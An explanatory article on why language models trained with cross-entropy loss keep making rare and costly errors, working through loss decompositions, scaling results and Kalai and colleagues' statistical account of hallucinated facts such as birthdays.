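# Errors That Remain After Cross-Entropy Training of Language Models, and Methods to Reduce Them

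## What does cross-entropy training optimise, and what is a residual error?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train one by adjusting the parameters of a neural network in many small steps, so that it assigns higher probability to text written by people or by other models. They do this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which measures how closely the model matches a body of text. Models gain most of their command of language and much of their factual knowledge this way, but they still produce wrong outputs. Some of these errors are harmless and others are serious, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Many researchers have tried to remove the remaining errors, either by changing the loss or by training the model further afterwards.

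### Predicting the next token

A model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which gives probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

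To generate text, a program picks one token, appends it to the input and repeats. Always picking the most probable token produces generic, repetitive prose, so most systems draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many that random draws pick them often enough to produce strange sentences. The usual remedy is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95.

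None of this drawing happens while the model learns from text. During training it predicts each token from the true preceding tokens, whatever it predicted a moment earlier, a practice that goes by the name of teacher forcing. For a text of T tokens the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/T) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_T | w₁ … w_T₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

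Suppose a medicine label reads "Take one tablet twice daily" and each word is one token. If the model gives probability 0.5 to "tablet", 0.3 to "twice" and 0.8 to "daily", the losses on those tokens, using natural logarithms, are 0.693, 1.204 and 0.223, and their average is 0.707. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The three probabilities multiply to 0.12, and −log 0.12 is the sum of the three losses, so lowering the loss raises the probability of the whole passage, which is why the method is also called maximum likelihood. The loss at "twice" is 1.204 however the model divides the remaining 0.7 among the other tokens in its vocabulary.

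### The floor under the loss

No model can bring the loss on real text down to zero, because the same opening words can continue in several ways. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the split as an exact identity. With p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's, and averaging over contexts,

cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

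The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, is the uncertainty that remains even when predicting with the true probabilities p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities q equal the true ones.

To see how the two parts behave, suppose that on real medicine labels "Take one tablet" is followed by "daily" 70% of the time and "twice" 30% of the time. It is never followed by "hourly", but the model gives "hourly" a small probability.

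| Next token | Share in real text | Model's probability | Term in the entropy | Term in the cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daily | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| twice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| hourly | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.611 | 0.631 |

The KL divergence is the difference between the totals, 0.020. The dangerous token has no term of its own in the loss because it never occurs in the text. It raises the loss only because the model gives it 0.02 of probability that should have gone to "daily".

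Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural language, so the floor can only be estimated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves of loss against model size for five public model families on web text from August 2026. By extrapolating the curves, they estimated the entropy at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. They capped the range because the floor cannot be higher than a loss that some model has already reached. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) relies on that reasoning alone. It takes the lowest loss of any model on its own texts, about 0.71 bits (0.49 nats) per byte, as a rough value for the entropy, though strictly this is an upper bound. The floor also depends on how much of the text a model can use, so a loss is irreducible only relative to the tokens in view. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context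 Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) defines the minimum loss separately for each context length.

The part of the loss above the floor shrinks slowly as models grow. In the public model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, it falls as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.31. By those fits, a model with ten times as many parameters still has roughly half to two thirds of it.

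Good calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match how often it is right, does not close the gap either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, which makes it perfectly calibrated but almost useless.

Splitting cross-entropy into entropy and KL divergence does not separate harmless variation from mistakes. Slightly overusing one of two synonyms adds to a model's KL divergence but is harmless. Falsehoods that people wrote in the training text are part of the true distribution, so a model with a KL divergence of zero would reproduce them at the rate at which people wrote them.

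### The stages of training

Developers use the cross-entropy loss at more than one stage of training. Pretraining applies it to trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. In the textbook order, supervised fine-tuning comes first and applies the same loss to instructions paired with good responses. Preference training follows, using pairs of responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Reinforcement learning scores responses the model has generated and makes the high-scoring ones more probable; it can be the method for preference training or a separate stage. The order varies in practice. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens and continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen ones. It then trained five specialist versions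 by reinforcement learning, merged them into one model, and did supervised fine-tuning last. Two of its smaller models had a further short stage of training on preference pairs, which the team collected from repetitive loops those models had fallen into. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference training when a program can check the answer.

### Residual errors and their sources

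A residual error is a wrong output that a model still produces with some probability after likelihood training, which minimises cross-entropy on given text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalise this by dividing all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and defining a model's error rate as the total probability it places on the errors. On this definition, the label model has a residual error of 2% even if no one has yet sampled "hourly".

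Kalai and colleagues also list sources of such errors, including a shortage of data. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from the rest of the text.

More data does not help when the model cannot represent the pattern. A trigram model, the standard design of the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model must assign the same probabilities to "her mind" and "his mind" after both. Averaged over the two prompts, it errs at least half the time. Modern models can fail in a similar way when counting letters. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, received the word DEEPSEEK as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and in ten trials it answered that the word has 2 or 3 Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which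 writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Assuming the two had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues attribute the error mainly to the model.

Prompts unlike the training text are another source of error. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. This question may be rare in training text, and some models may answer it incorrectly. They also list problems that are computationally too hard for any system, such as decrypting a message without the key.

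The remaining errors are those in the training text itself, which a model seems to filter out only in part. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability against every wrong solution that his error generator could have written. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of these models (86 million parameters) scored 59%, while the smaller ones showed no filtering. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when he compared only solutions of equal length. In a further test on models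 of up to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share fell from five points above 50% to seven below when the wrong answers followed a pattern that the model could learn. Models did favour the truth over one false rule of a different design, for reasons Krestnikov could not determine, and all these models are tiny by current standards. Still, the result fits the training objective, because consistent falsehood is as predictable as truth, and a model that predicts it well has a lower loss on text that contains it.

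The sources of error are hard to tell apart in deployed models. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) searched large text collections for the origins of false statements by models including GPT-4 and Llama 3. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was often in the text. When models described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names rarely shared a document, so there was little to copy. When models invented software packages, between 38% and 72% of the names occurred in the text, depending on the model. Many of these names correctly referred to a file in someone's own project or a function in another package, and became errors only when a model presented them as packages to install. The counts are small (the 72% is 21 names out of 29), and the researchers could search the actual training data for only one model,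 OLMo. They used public collections as stand-ins for the rest. The models are also old now, so the proportions deserve less weight than the finding that no single cause covers all the cases.

### Frequency, severity and share of the loss

"Reducing errors" can mean reducing any of at least three quantities, which people often treat as one. The 2% on "hourly" illustrates how they differ.

An error's frequency, meaning how often it appears in a model's outputs, depends on training, the prompts users send and how tokens are sampled. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of "hourly" from 2% to about 0.07%, but the loss stays at 0.631 because developers normally compute it from the unaltered probabilities. When the wrong token is the most probable one, lowering the temperature makes the error more frequent.

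Severity is the harm or loss of use that an error causes. If "hourly" in the table were replaced with "dialy", a misspelling of "daily", every number would stay the same, although "hourly" could poison a patient and "dialy" would do little harm. Two models with the same error rate can also differ in severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compares two open-weight models that both have an error rate of 0.586, but one model's errors are clearly more often severe.

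An error's share of the loss is the amount by which the cross-entropy would fall if the error disappeared. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) breaks the loss down by token. A token's total loss is the sum of −log p over all its occurrences, and the overall cross-entropy is the average loss per token type, weighted by how often each type occurs. A large share can therefore come from a common token that the model predicts fairly well or from a rarer one that it predicts badly. The weights come from the training text, so they don't measure what users will ask or how a wrong answer would affect them.

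### The 2020 statement of the mismatch

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described this gap in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, when explaining why they trained summarisation models on human judgments. They wrote that the maximum likelihood objective has "no distinction between important errors", such as making up facts, and unimportant ones, such as choosing the exact word from a set of synonyms. The loss does distinguish between errors, but only by how much probability they take from the tokens that actually occur. The criticism also applies only while the fit is imperfect, because at a KL divergence of zero the only remaining errors would be those in the text itself. Until then, training lowers the loss wherever it is easiest to lower, whether or not that reduces the important errors.

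Stiennon and colleagues named two further causes. The first is that likelihood training pushes a model to give probability to every human demonstration, including poor ones. A better fit makes this worse, because the model reproduces mediocre summaries more faithfully. The second is that the model learns from text it is given but must then continue text it has written itself. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that under teacher forcing the loss never includes the model's own generations, so training does not correct for the effect of an early mistake on later tokens. Researchers call this exposure bias. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that matched the data distribution exactly would not have this problem, because its text would be indistinguishable from its training text, but that no real model achieves such a match.

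## Why does the loss barely register rare and costly errors?

Besides ignoring severity, the cross-entropy loss gives little weight to errors in rare contexts. Two invented mismatches show how lopsided the result can be.

### A synonym and a falsehood

Suppose that at one position in ten, people use two synonyms, such as "big" and "large", equally often, but a model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The KL divergence at each of these positions is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or 0.0204 nats. At one position in a thousand, the same model gives 1% probability to a dangerous falsehood that nobody in the data wrote, and divides the other 99% in the right proportions. The divergence there is −log 0.99, or 0.01005 nats.

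| | Synonyms | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Positions affected | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence at each of them (nats) | 0.0204 | 0.01005 |
| Addition to the average loss (nats) | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Effect per million generated tokens | 10,000 extra uses of one synonym | 10 falsehoods |

The harmless mismatch in synonyms adds about 200 times as much to the loss as the dangerous falsehood. The falsehood would add as much only if the model gave it 87% probability at those positions instead of 1%. Even at 1%, a service that generates a billion tokens a day would produce the falsehood about 10,000 times a day.

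Most of the factor of 200 comes from rarity. At a single position, the synonym error adds only twice as much to the loss as the falsehood, even though it shifts ten percentage points of probability rather than one. If the model had been off by one point on the synonyms, at 51% and 49%, the divergence would have been 0.0002 nats, a fiftieth of the falsehood's. The divergence grows with the square of the shift for small shifts between words that people do use, but in direct proportion to the probability given to words that never occur. Impossible continuations therefore add more to the loss per percentage point than slightly wrong proportions do, but the loss weights each error by how often its context occurs, regardless of how severe the consequences are.

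The imbalance is even larger in the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update to the model's parameters. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the model's probability for that token minus the true probability. The model overestimates the synonym's probability by 0.1 at one position in ten, and the falsehood's by 0.01 at one position in a thousand. Averaged over the text, the gradient for the synonym's score is therefore 1,000 times as large as the gradient for the falsehood's.

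### What a low loss does guarantee

A low loss puts a ceiling on the probability of an error, though usually a high one. Let P be the true distribution over whole outputs, Q the model's distribution, and ε the total probability that Q gives to a set of errors that never occur in the data. Now sort all outputs into two groups, the errors and everything else. P gives these groups probabilities of 0 and 1, and Q gives them ε and 1 − ε. Merging outputs into groups can never increase the KL divergence, so

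KL(P‖Q) ≥ 1 × log(1 / (1 − ε)) = −log(1 − ε)

and therefore

ε ≤ 1 − exp(−KL)

If the worst of the errors costs C, the expected harm is at most C × (1 − exp(−KL)).

The divergence in this formula is for the whole output, summed over its tokens. A model within 0.001 nats per token of the floor would be a very good fit, but over 1,000 tokens the divergence adds up to 1 nat, and the bound is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. To guarantee an error probability of at most 1%, the model would have to come within 0.00001 nats per token of the floor. Nobody could confirm that it had, because the estimates of the floor by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues span 0.074 nats per byte.

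The bound describes the worst case, in which all of the divergence comes from errors and the model reproduces the proportions among correct outputs exactly. In real models, much of the divergence presumably comes from harmless mismatches in those proportions. In the example above, the synonyms and the falsehood together produce a divergence of 2.05 nats over 1,000 tokens. For that divergence, the bound allows an error probability of up to 87%, while the actual probability of the falsehood is about 1%. The total divergence is therefore not enough to determine how much of it comes from errors.

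The guarantee is weaker if people sometimes write the error. If they do so with probability r, Pinsker's inequality implies that the model's probability of writing it is at most r + √(KL/2). At a divergence of 0.01 nats, this limit is seven percentage points above r, compared with a total of 1% for an error that never appears in the data. Both bounds assume that users' prompts resemble the data and that the program samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.

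### The proper-scoring objection

A defender of likelihood training can argue that the loss is not at fault. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises its expected value only by giving the true probabilities. A perfect fit therefore gives the falsehood a probability of zero, however rare its context, and leaves no errors beyond those in the data. On this view, the loss should not include the consequences of errors, because people can weigh those when they decide how to act. For example, a farmer and a pilot can use the same accurate rain forecast, and each can consider what an error would mean for them.

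This is correct about the optimum, but we cannot infer from it how a model that falls short of the optimum will distribute its remaining mistakes. Applying costs after training also requires accurate small probabilities, which the loss constrains least in rare contexts. Finite data and limited capacity keep models from reaching the optimum, and flawed training text makes the optimum itself wrong.

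On a task with a single right answer, only the true rule would minimise the loss given infinite data. Yang, Puli and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Learning Is Not A Race* that many other rules can bring the loss close to zero on a finite training set. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to copy a letter from the start of a string to its end. In 80% of the strings, the padding in between repeated the letter that comes next in the alphabet, so a model could also find the answer by reading the padding and going back one letter. In the other 20%, the padding was random. Every model learned the training strings perfectly and got all new strings with repeated-letter padding right. On new strings with random padding, accuracy fell as the number of strings in each context window increased. The worst runs did no better than chance, at about one right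 answer in 26.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to "unequal learning". The easy strings dominate the early updates, so the model learns the shortcut almost at once. The loss on those strings then drops to zero and they stop contributing to the gradient. This leaves only the hard strings, which a model with enough capacity can memorise. The set-up favours memorisation more than ordinary pretraining does, since the models saw the same strings up to 400 times, and the hard strings were not rare, as they made up a fifth of the data. Still, some models had a training loss of essentially zero while performing at chance on a fifth of the new cases. For isolated facts, where there is no rule to learn, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate.

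More data does not help a model that is too small. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue from the usual scaling laws that a small model's loss levels off above a larger one's even with unlimited data, so part of the distribution must remain unlearned. They work out which part for a simplified mixture of regression tasks. A model with room for N features ends up keeping the N with the highest utility, where

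utility = frequency of the task × the feature's contribution to that task

A feature that matters to one prompt in a million thus loses its place to a minor refinement of some common task, however harmful the resulting errors are. The small models could have learned each of these tasks alone, so competition between the tasks limits what they learn.

To test this in real pretraining, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text mixed with two artificial tasks, which were comparing two tokens by a hidden order and modular addition. Task examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Models learned the tasks in order of frequency, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. In small models, updates from ordinary text seem to overwrite what the model learned from a rare example before the next one arrives. Consistent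 with this, models did worse when the examples came in larger groups with longer gaps, even at the same overall frequency. The researchers did not test the largest current models or models trained on unusually large amounts of data. Those may well learn tasks this rare, in which case the competition would apply to rarer ones.

Neither more data nor more capacity solves the problem of flawed text, because a perfect fit includes the falsehoods that people wrote.

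### The last fractions of a bit

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, argues that small reductions in loss can hide large gains in ability. A model that predicts text one character at a time has a loss of 8 bits per character when it guesses at random. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4. After that, each further reduction of a tenth of a bit takes more training. In one of Branwen's examples, a model must predict whether Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" or "he" likes sweet things. Picking the pronoun at random adds one bit of loss compared with always getting it right. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, although any human reader would notice the mistake. Errors such as calling someone dead ten sentences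 after calling them alive add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest" and compares them to human decisions, where one bad choice among millions can put a person in prison or kill them. The Interconnects newsletter article *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly argues that the last few tokens a model gets wrong can determine whether it solves a hard problem.

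The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that learning important abilities can reduce the loss very little. The remaining loss may not come mainly from missing abilities, since it also includes uncertainty about which synonym comes next. Branwen raises a related doubt, that a model might learn only surface detail during training and never learn to reason.

The losses on individual tokens support the doubt. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the losses of models from the open Pythia family on about 10 million tokens. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but they contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model had given a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. Nobody could have predicted some of those tokens. The dangerous falsehood, however, arises where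 the loss is close to zero. If only one continuation is right and the model gives it 99%, the loss on that token is only 0.0145 bits, even though the model gives the remaining 1% to wrong continuations.

Bigger models do not make such a position stand out. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss according to the rank of the correct token, meaning the number of other tokens that the model scored higher. The split is exact:

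cross-entropy = error-entropy + self-alignment − confidence

Error-entropy is the entropy of the distribution of these ranks, and it is low when the correct token nearly always comes first. Self-alignment is the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's typical probabilities for correct tokens at each rank, rescaled to sum to one. Confidence is the logarithm of the sum of those probabilities before rescaling, so it rises when the model gives correct tokens more probability overall.

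Across 32 models, Yan and colleagues found that only error-entropy fell reliably as a power of model size, although confidence also followed a power law closely among the GPT-2 models on one of the three datasets. Error-entropy made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones. In the case of the falsehood, the correct word already ranks first, with 99% of the probability, so its rank error is zero and error-entropy cannot improve there. A program that samples from the model will still produce the falsehood once in a hundred tries.

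### Rare patterns come late

Michaud and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the order in which models learn. They assumed that predicting text requires many separate skills, that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it acquires the most frequently needed skills first. They further assumed that the need for the k-th skill falls off as k^−(α+1). If every skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, then after n skills the avoidable loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills still missing:

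Σ k^−(α+1) over all k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α

This reproduces the smooth power law seen in the total loss, even though the model learns each skill suddenly. With α = 0.083, the value measured on Pythia, predicting text requires the most common skill about 1,800 times as often as the thousandth.

Networks trained on an artificial mixture of 500 subtasks did learn them roughly in order of frequency. The evidence from language was weaker. On most tokens, Pythia's loss fell over several increases in model size rather than all at once, and Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that skills are discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later found that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps.

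The same ordering appears in much larger experiments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. A token's loss typically stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training, then levelled off again. The drop came later for rare tokens than for frequent ones, and later when a prediction depended on a long stretch of earlier text. On average, it also came later in code and reasoning than in books, papers and general web pages. Because these results are averages over groups of tokens, and frequency, difficulty and context length are correlated, they do not isolate the effect of rarity as Huang and colleagues' inserted tasks do. They still help explain why some researchers have tried losses that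 give rare tokens more weight.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked performance on simple tasks in four model families, from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that skills emerged in a consistent order. Validation loss, the loss on text held out from training, doesn't show this order because it measures how much a model has improved overall, not which skills it has acquired.

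Until a model learns a rare rule, it may rely on a shortcut that gives plausible but wrong answers. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models that must choose between two named entities first favour the one they have seen more often, may then favour whichever comes first or last in the prompt, and learn to compare the two late in training. When examples of the task made up only 0.01% of the training data, the model never learned to compare and kept choosing by position.

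Frequency is only part of the explanation. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small models on rare words after training them on either 10 million or 100 million words. The models trained on the larger corpus did better even on words that occurred the same number of times in both, apparently because they had learned more from the surrounding text. More training text can therefore reduce some rare errors even if it adds no examples of the word or pattern involved.

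### Ambiguous contexts leak probability

The two kinds of mismatch are related, although the synonyms and the falsehood have so far been at separate positions. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) found that models fit a context with many possible continuations less accurately than an equally common context with fewer.

Their theory covers the last layer of a network, which turns a vector summarising the context into scores for the next token. If k tokens are equally likely to come next, storing that distribution takes about k times as much capacity as storing one with a single continuation, and the vector needs a length proportional to k. Late in training, the KL divergence at time t is roughly proportional to k/t, so it remains about 20 times as large for a context with 20 equally likely next tokens as for a context with one. Training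 on one observed token at a time, instead of on the true probabilities, adds noise that is zero for a single continuation and increases with k.

Zucchet and colleagues trained a small transformer on text generated from the three-word statistics of a collection of children's stories. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could check every prediction to see what form the misfit takes. In ambiguous contexts, the model consistently gave some probability to words that never follow them. Longer vectors and training on the true probabilities each reduced the misfit in these contexts but made almost no difference in predictable ones. Longer training and more capacity helped in both kinds of context.

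Zucchet and colleagues found the same relation between ambiguity and misfit in OLMo-2. They used the 13-billion-parameter version as a stand-in for the true distribution when evaluating the 1-billion-parameter version. The larger model is imperfect and cannot show which words are truly impossible, so the evidence that probability leaks to such words comes from the small experiment. Most of the leaked probability may well go to harmless words. The researchers expect larger models to leak less, but expect part of the distribution to remain unlearned at any size.

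## Why do well-trained models still invent rare facts?

Larger models and longer training reduce errors caused by a poor fit, but they cannot supply facts that the training text leaves out. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues argue that likelihood training produces such inventions even when the training text contains no falsehoods. This claim needs a proof because some models never err. A model that answered every question with "I don't know", or only recited passages from an error-free training text, would make no errors, but it would be a poor match for the distribution of text it is trained to match. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would also make no errors, but training it would take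 an unrealistic amount of data. Their proof therefore covers models that fit the distribution reasonably well from a limited sample.

### From generating text to judging it

The proof relates generation to a simpler task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a plausible string and must decide whether it is valid or an error. Half of the test strings are valid and drawn from the distribution P of the training text, and the other half are drawn uniformly from the set E of all plausible errors. After decades of study, learning theorists know a good deal about when yes-or-no classification must fail.

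Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a string as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to reject it otherwise. The theorem then states that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the total probability the model's distribution Q places on errors, and |V| is the number of valid strings. The last term is δ = |Q(A) − P(A)|, where A is the set of strings the classifier accepts. It is the gap between the model's total probability for those strings and their share of real text.

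The bound follows from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. Each error it wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model but a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The valid strings it wrongly rejects have a share of real text equal to twice their weight in the test. The model must give the same total probability, to within δ, to all strings with a model probability of at most 1/|E|. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because there are at most |V| of them, and the rest falls on errors.

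Suppose a certain person's birthday is missing from a model's training data. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", but real text about this person always gives the date. If the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, every date is below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier rejects them all, including the right one, so it gets the valid half of the test wrong and δ is zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

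A model that always said "I don't know" would have an error rate of zero, but it would achieve this by departing from the text it was trained on. The classifier would accept a response that has a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in real text, so δ would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

### Why training makes δ small

Cross-entropy training works against such departures. Take a model, multiply the probabilities of all the strings in A by a number s, and rescale everything so that the total is one again. The loss on whole outputs becomes

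L(s) = L(1) − P(A) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) × Q(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this curve is Q(A) − P(A), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues conclude that δ should be small in any family of models flexible enough to approximate this rescaling.

However, correcting δ lowers the loss only slightly. If the strings in A make up 40% of real text but receive only 30% of the model's probability, the best choice of s lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats for a whole output, which is very little per token. A low loss therefore does not guarantee a small δ. The argument assumes that training has found this adjustment, which is plausible because a single number corrects all outputs at once.

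There is little direct evidence on δ in large models. Kalai and colleagues point to results for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala noted about the same results in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that choosing between four letters differs from generating statements. An auditor could estimate δ by checking how often real texts and the model's own outputs exceed the threshold, but this becomes difficult when each fact can be phrased in many ways.

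### Facts that follow no pattern

The theorem is informative only where the misclassification rate is known. Kalai and colleagues work out that rate for what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list of candidates, so the answers to other questions give no clue. In the training text, some questions come with the right answer and others with "I don't know".

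The error rate then depends on the probability that a new question is one the training text never answered. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such probabilities, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. In a random sample, the fraction of items that occur exactly once is roughly the probability that the next item will be new. This works because an item removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next draw, and it is new to the rest of the sample exactly when it occurred only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 50 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 5% chance of belonging to a species not yet on the list.

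For language models, Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Training reveals nothing about the answers it never included, so one can imagine drawing those answers after training has finished. By then the classifier's verdict on every candidate is fixed, and on average it does no better than a coin toss. Doubling its misclassification rate therefore gives at least roughly the probability of meeting an unanswered question, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99% over the random answers and training examples, any training method gives

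error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. The same theorem shows that this is close to the best possible bound, because a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate below about 20.1% here. Such a model memorises every answer it has seen, outputs "I don't know" as often as it appears in the corpus, and otherwise picks a date at random. The bound weakens with fewer examples, falling to 7.7% minus δ at a million statements and below zero at 10,000.

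The calibrated model just described correctly recalls every birthday it saw once, and its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw. The singleton rate is therefore not the share of facts that the model saw once and then got wrong. A real network may also fail to retain a fact from a single exposure, as the small models did with rare tasks in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, and this would add to the errors. The rate is also an average over questions in the same proportions as in the training text, so people would see fewer errors if they asked mostly about celebrities and more if they asked about their neighbours.

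### Why the model guesses

A model in this position produces a date because the loss penalises it for answering "I don't know". If it spreads probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is log 365, or 5.9 nats, each time a new birthday appears in the text, and without further information no model can do better on average. Moving half of that probability to "I don't know" would add 0.69 nats whenever the writer gave a date, which writers usually do because people who write about a birthday usually know it.

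Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve this, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*. Their theorem holds even when the training text has no errors and many abstentions. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the writers did on each kind of question, but what the writers didn't know has no particular connection with what the model doesn't know.

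### When the right answer was in the text

Nearly every country's capital appears many times in training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem predicts no errors. Models do in fact rarely get capitals wrong. Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, even though authors, universities and indexes all repeat real references, which should make errors similarly rare. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, still lists between 152 and 433 incorrect references in answers to research questions for each of seven configurations of models from around the end of 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

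Kalai and colleagues say that these cases do not contradict a lower bound, and suggest that poor models may be the cause. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would. Ravichander and colleagues traced cases where models gave the wrong college for a US senator. These may be another example, since the right college was often in the training text.

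The Is-It-Valid reduction covers poor models as well. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given design can reach, at any threshold. The error rate is then at least 2 × opt − |V|/|E| − δ, with the ratio adjusted when there are several prompts. If every question has exactly one valid answer and at least C choices, a cleaner bound holds:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

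In the trigram example of "her mind" and "his mind", C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the error rate is at least one half. This version of the bound has no calibration term δ, so it applies even to a badly calibrated trigram model, though it assumes the model never abstains. A better model design would eliminate this error, but no design can recover a birthday that is not in the training text.

### What the assumptions hide

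The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. It also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text, which Kalai and colleagues accept is unrealistic. They expect the error rate to be higher when any of these assumptions fails.

The assumption that facts follow no pattern, by contrast, can make the singleton rate overstate the errors. Many facts are partly predictable from others, as a person's first name may hint at the decade of their birth. If such clues narrowed every unseen answer down to two equally likely candidates, a calibrated model would be wrong on about half of those questions instead of nearly all of them. No one can say how large the overstatement is without knowing which patterns the model has learned.

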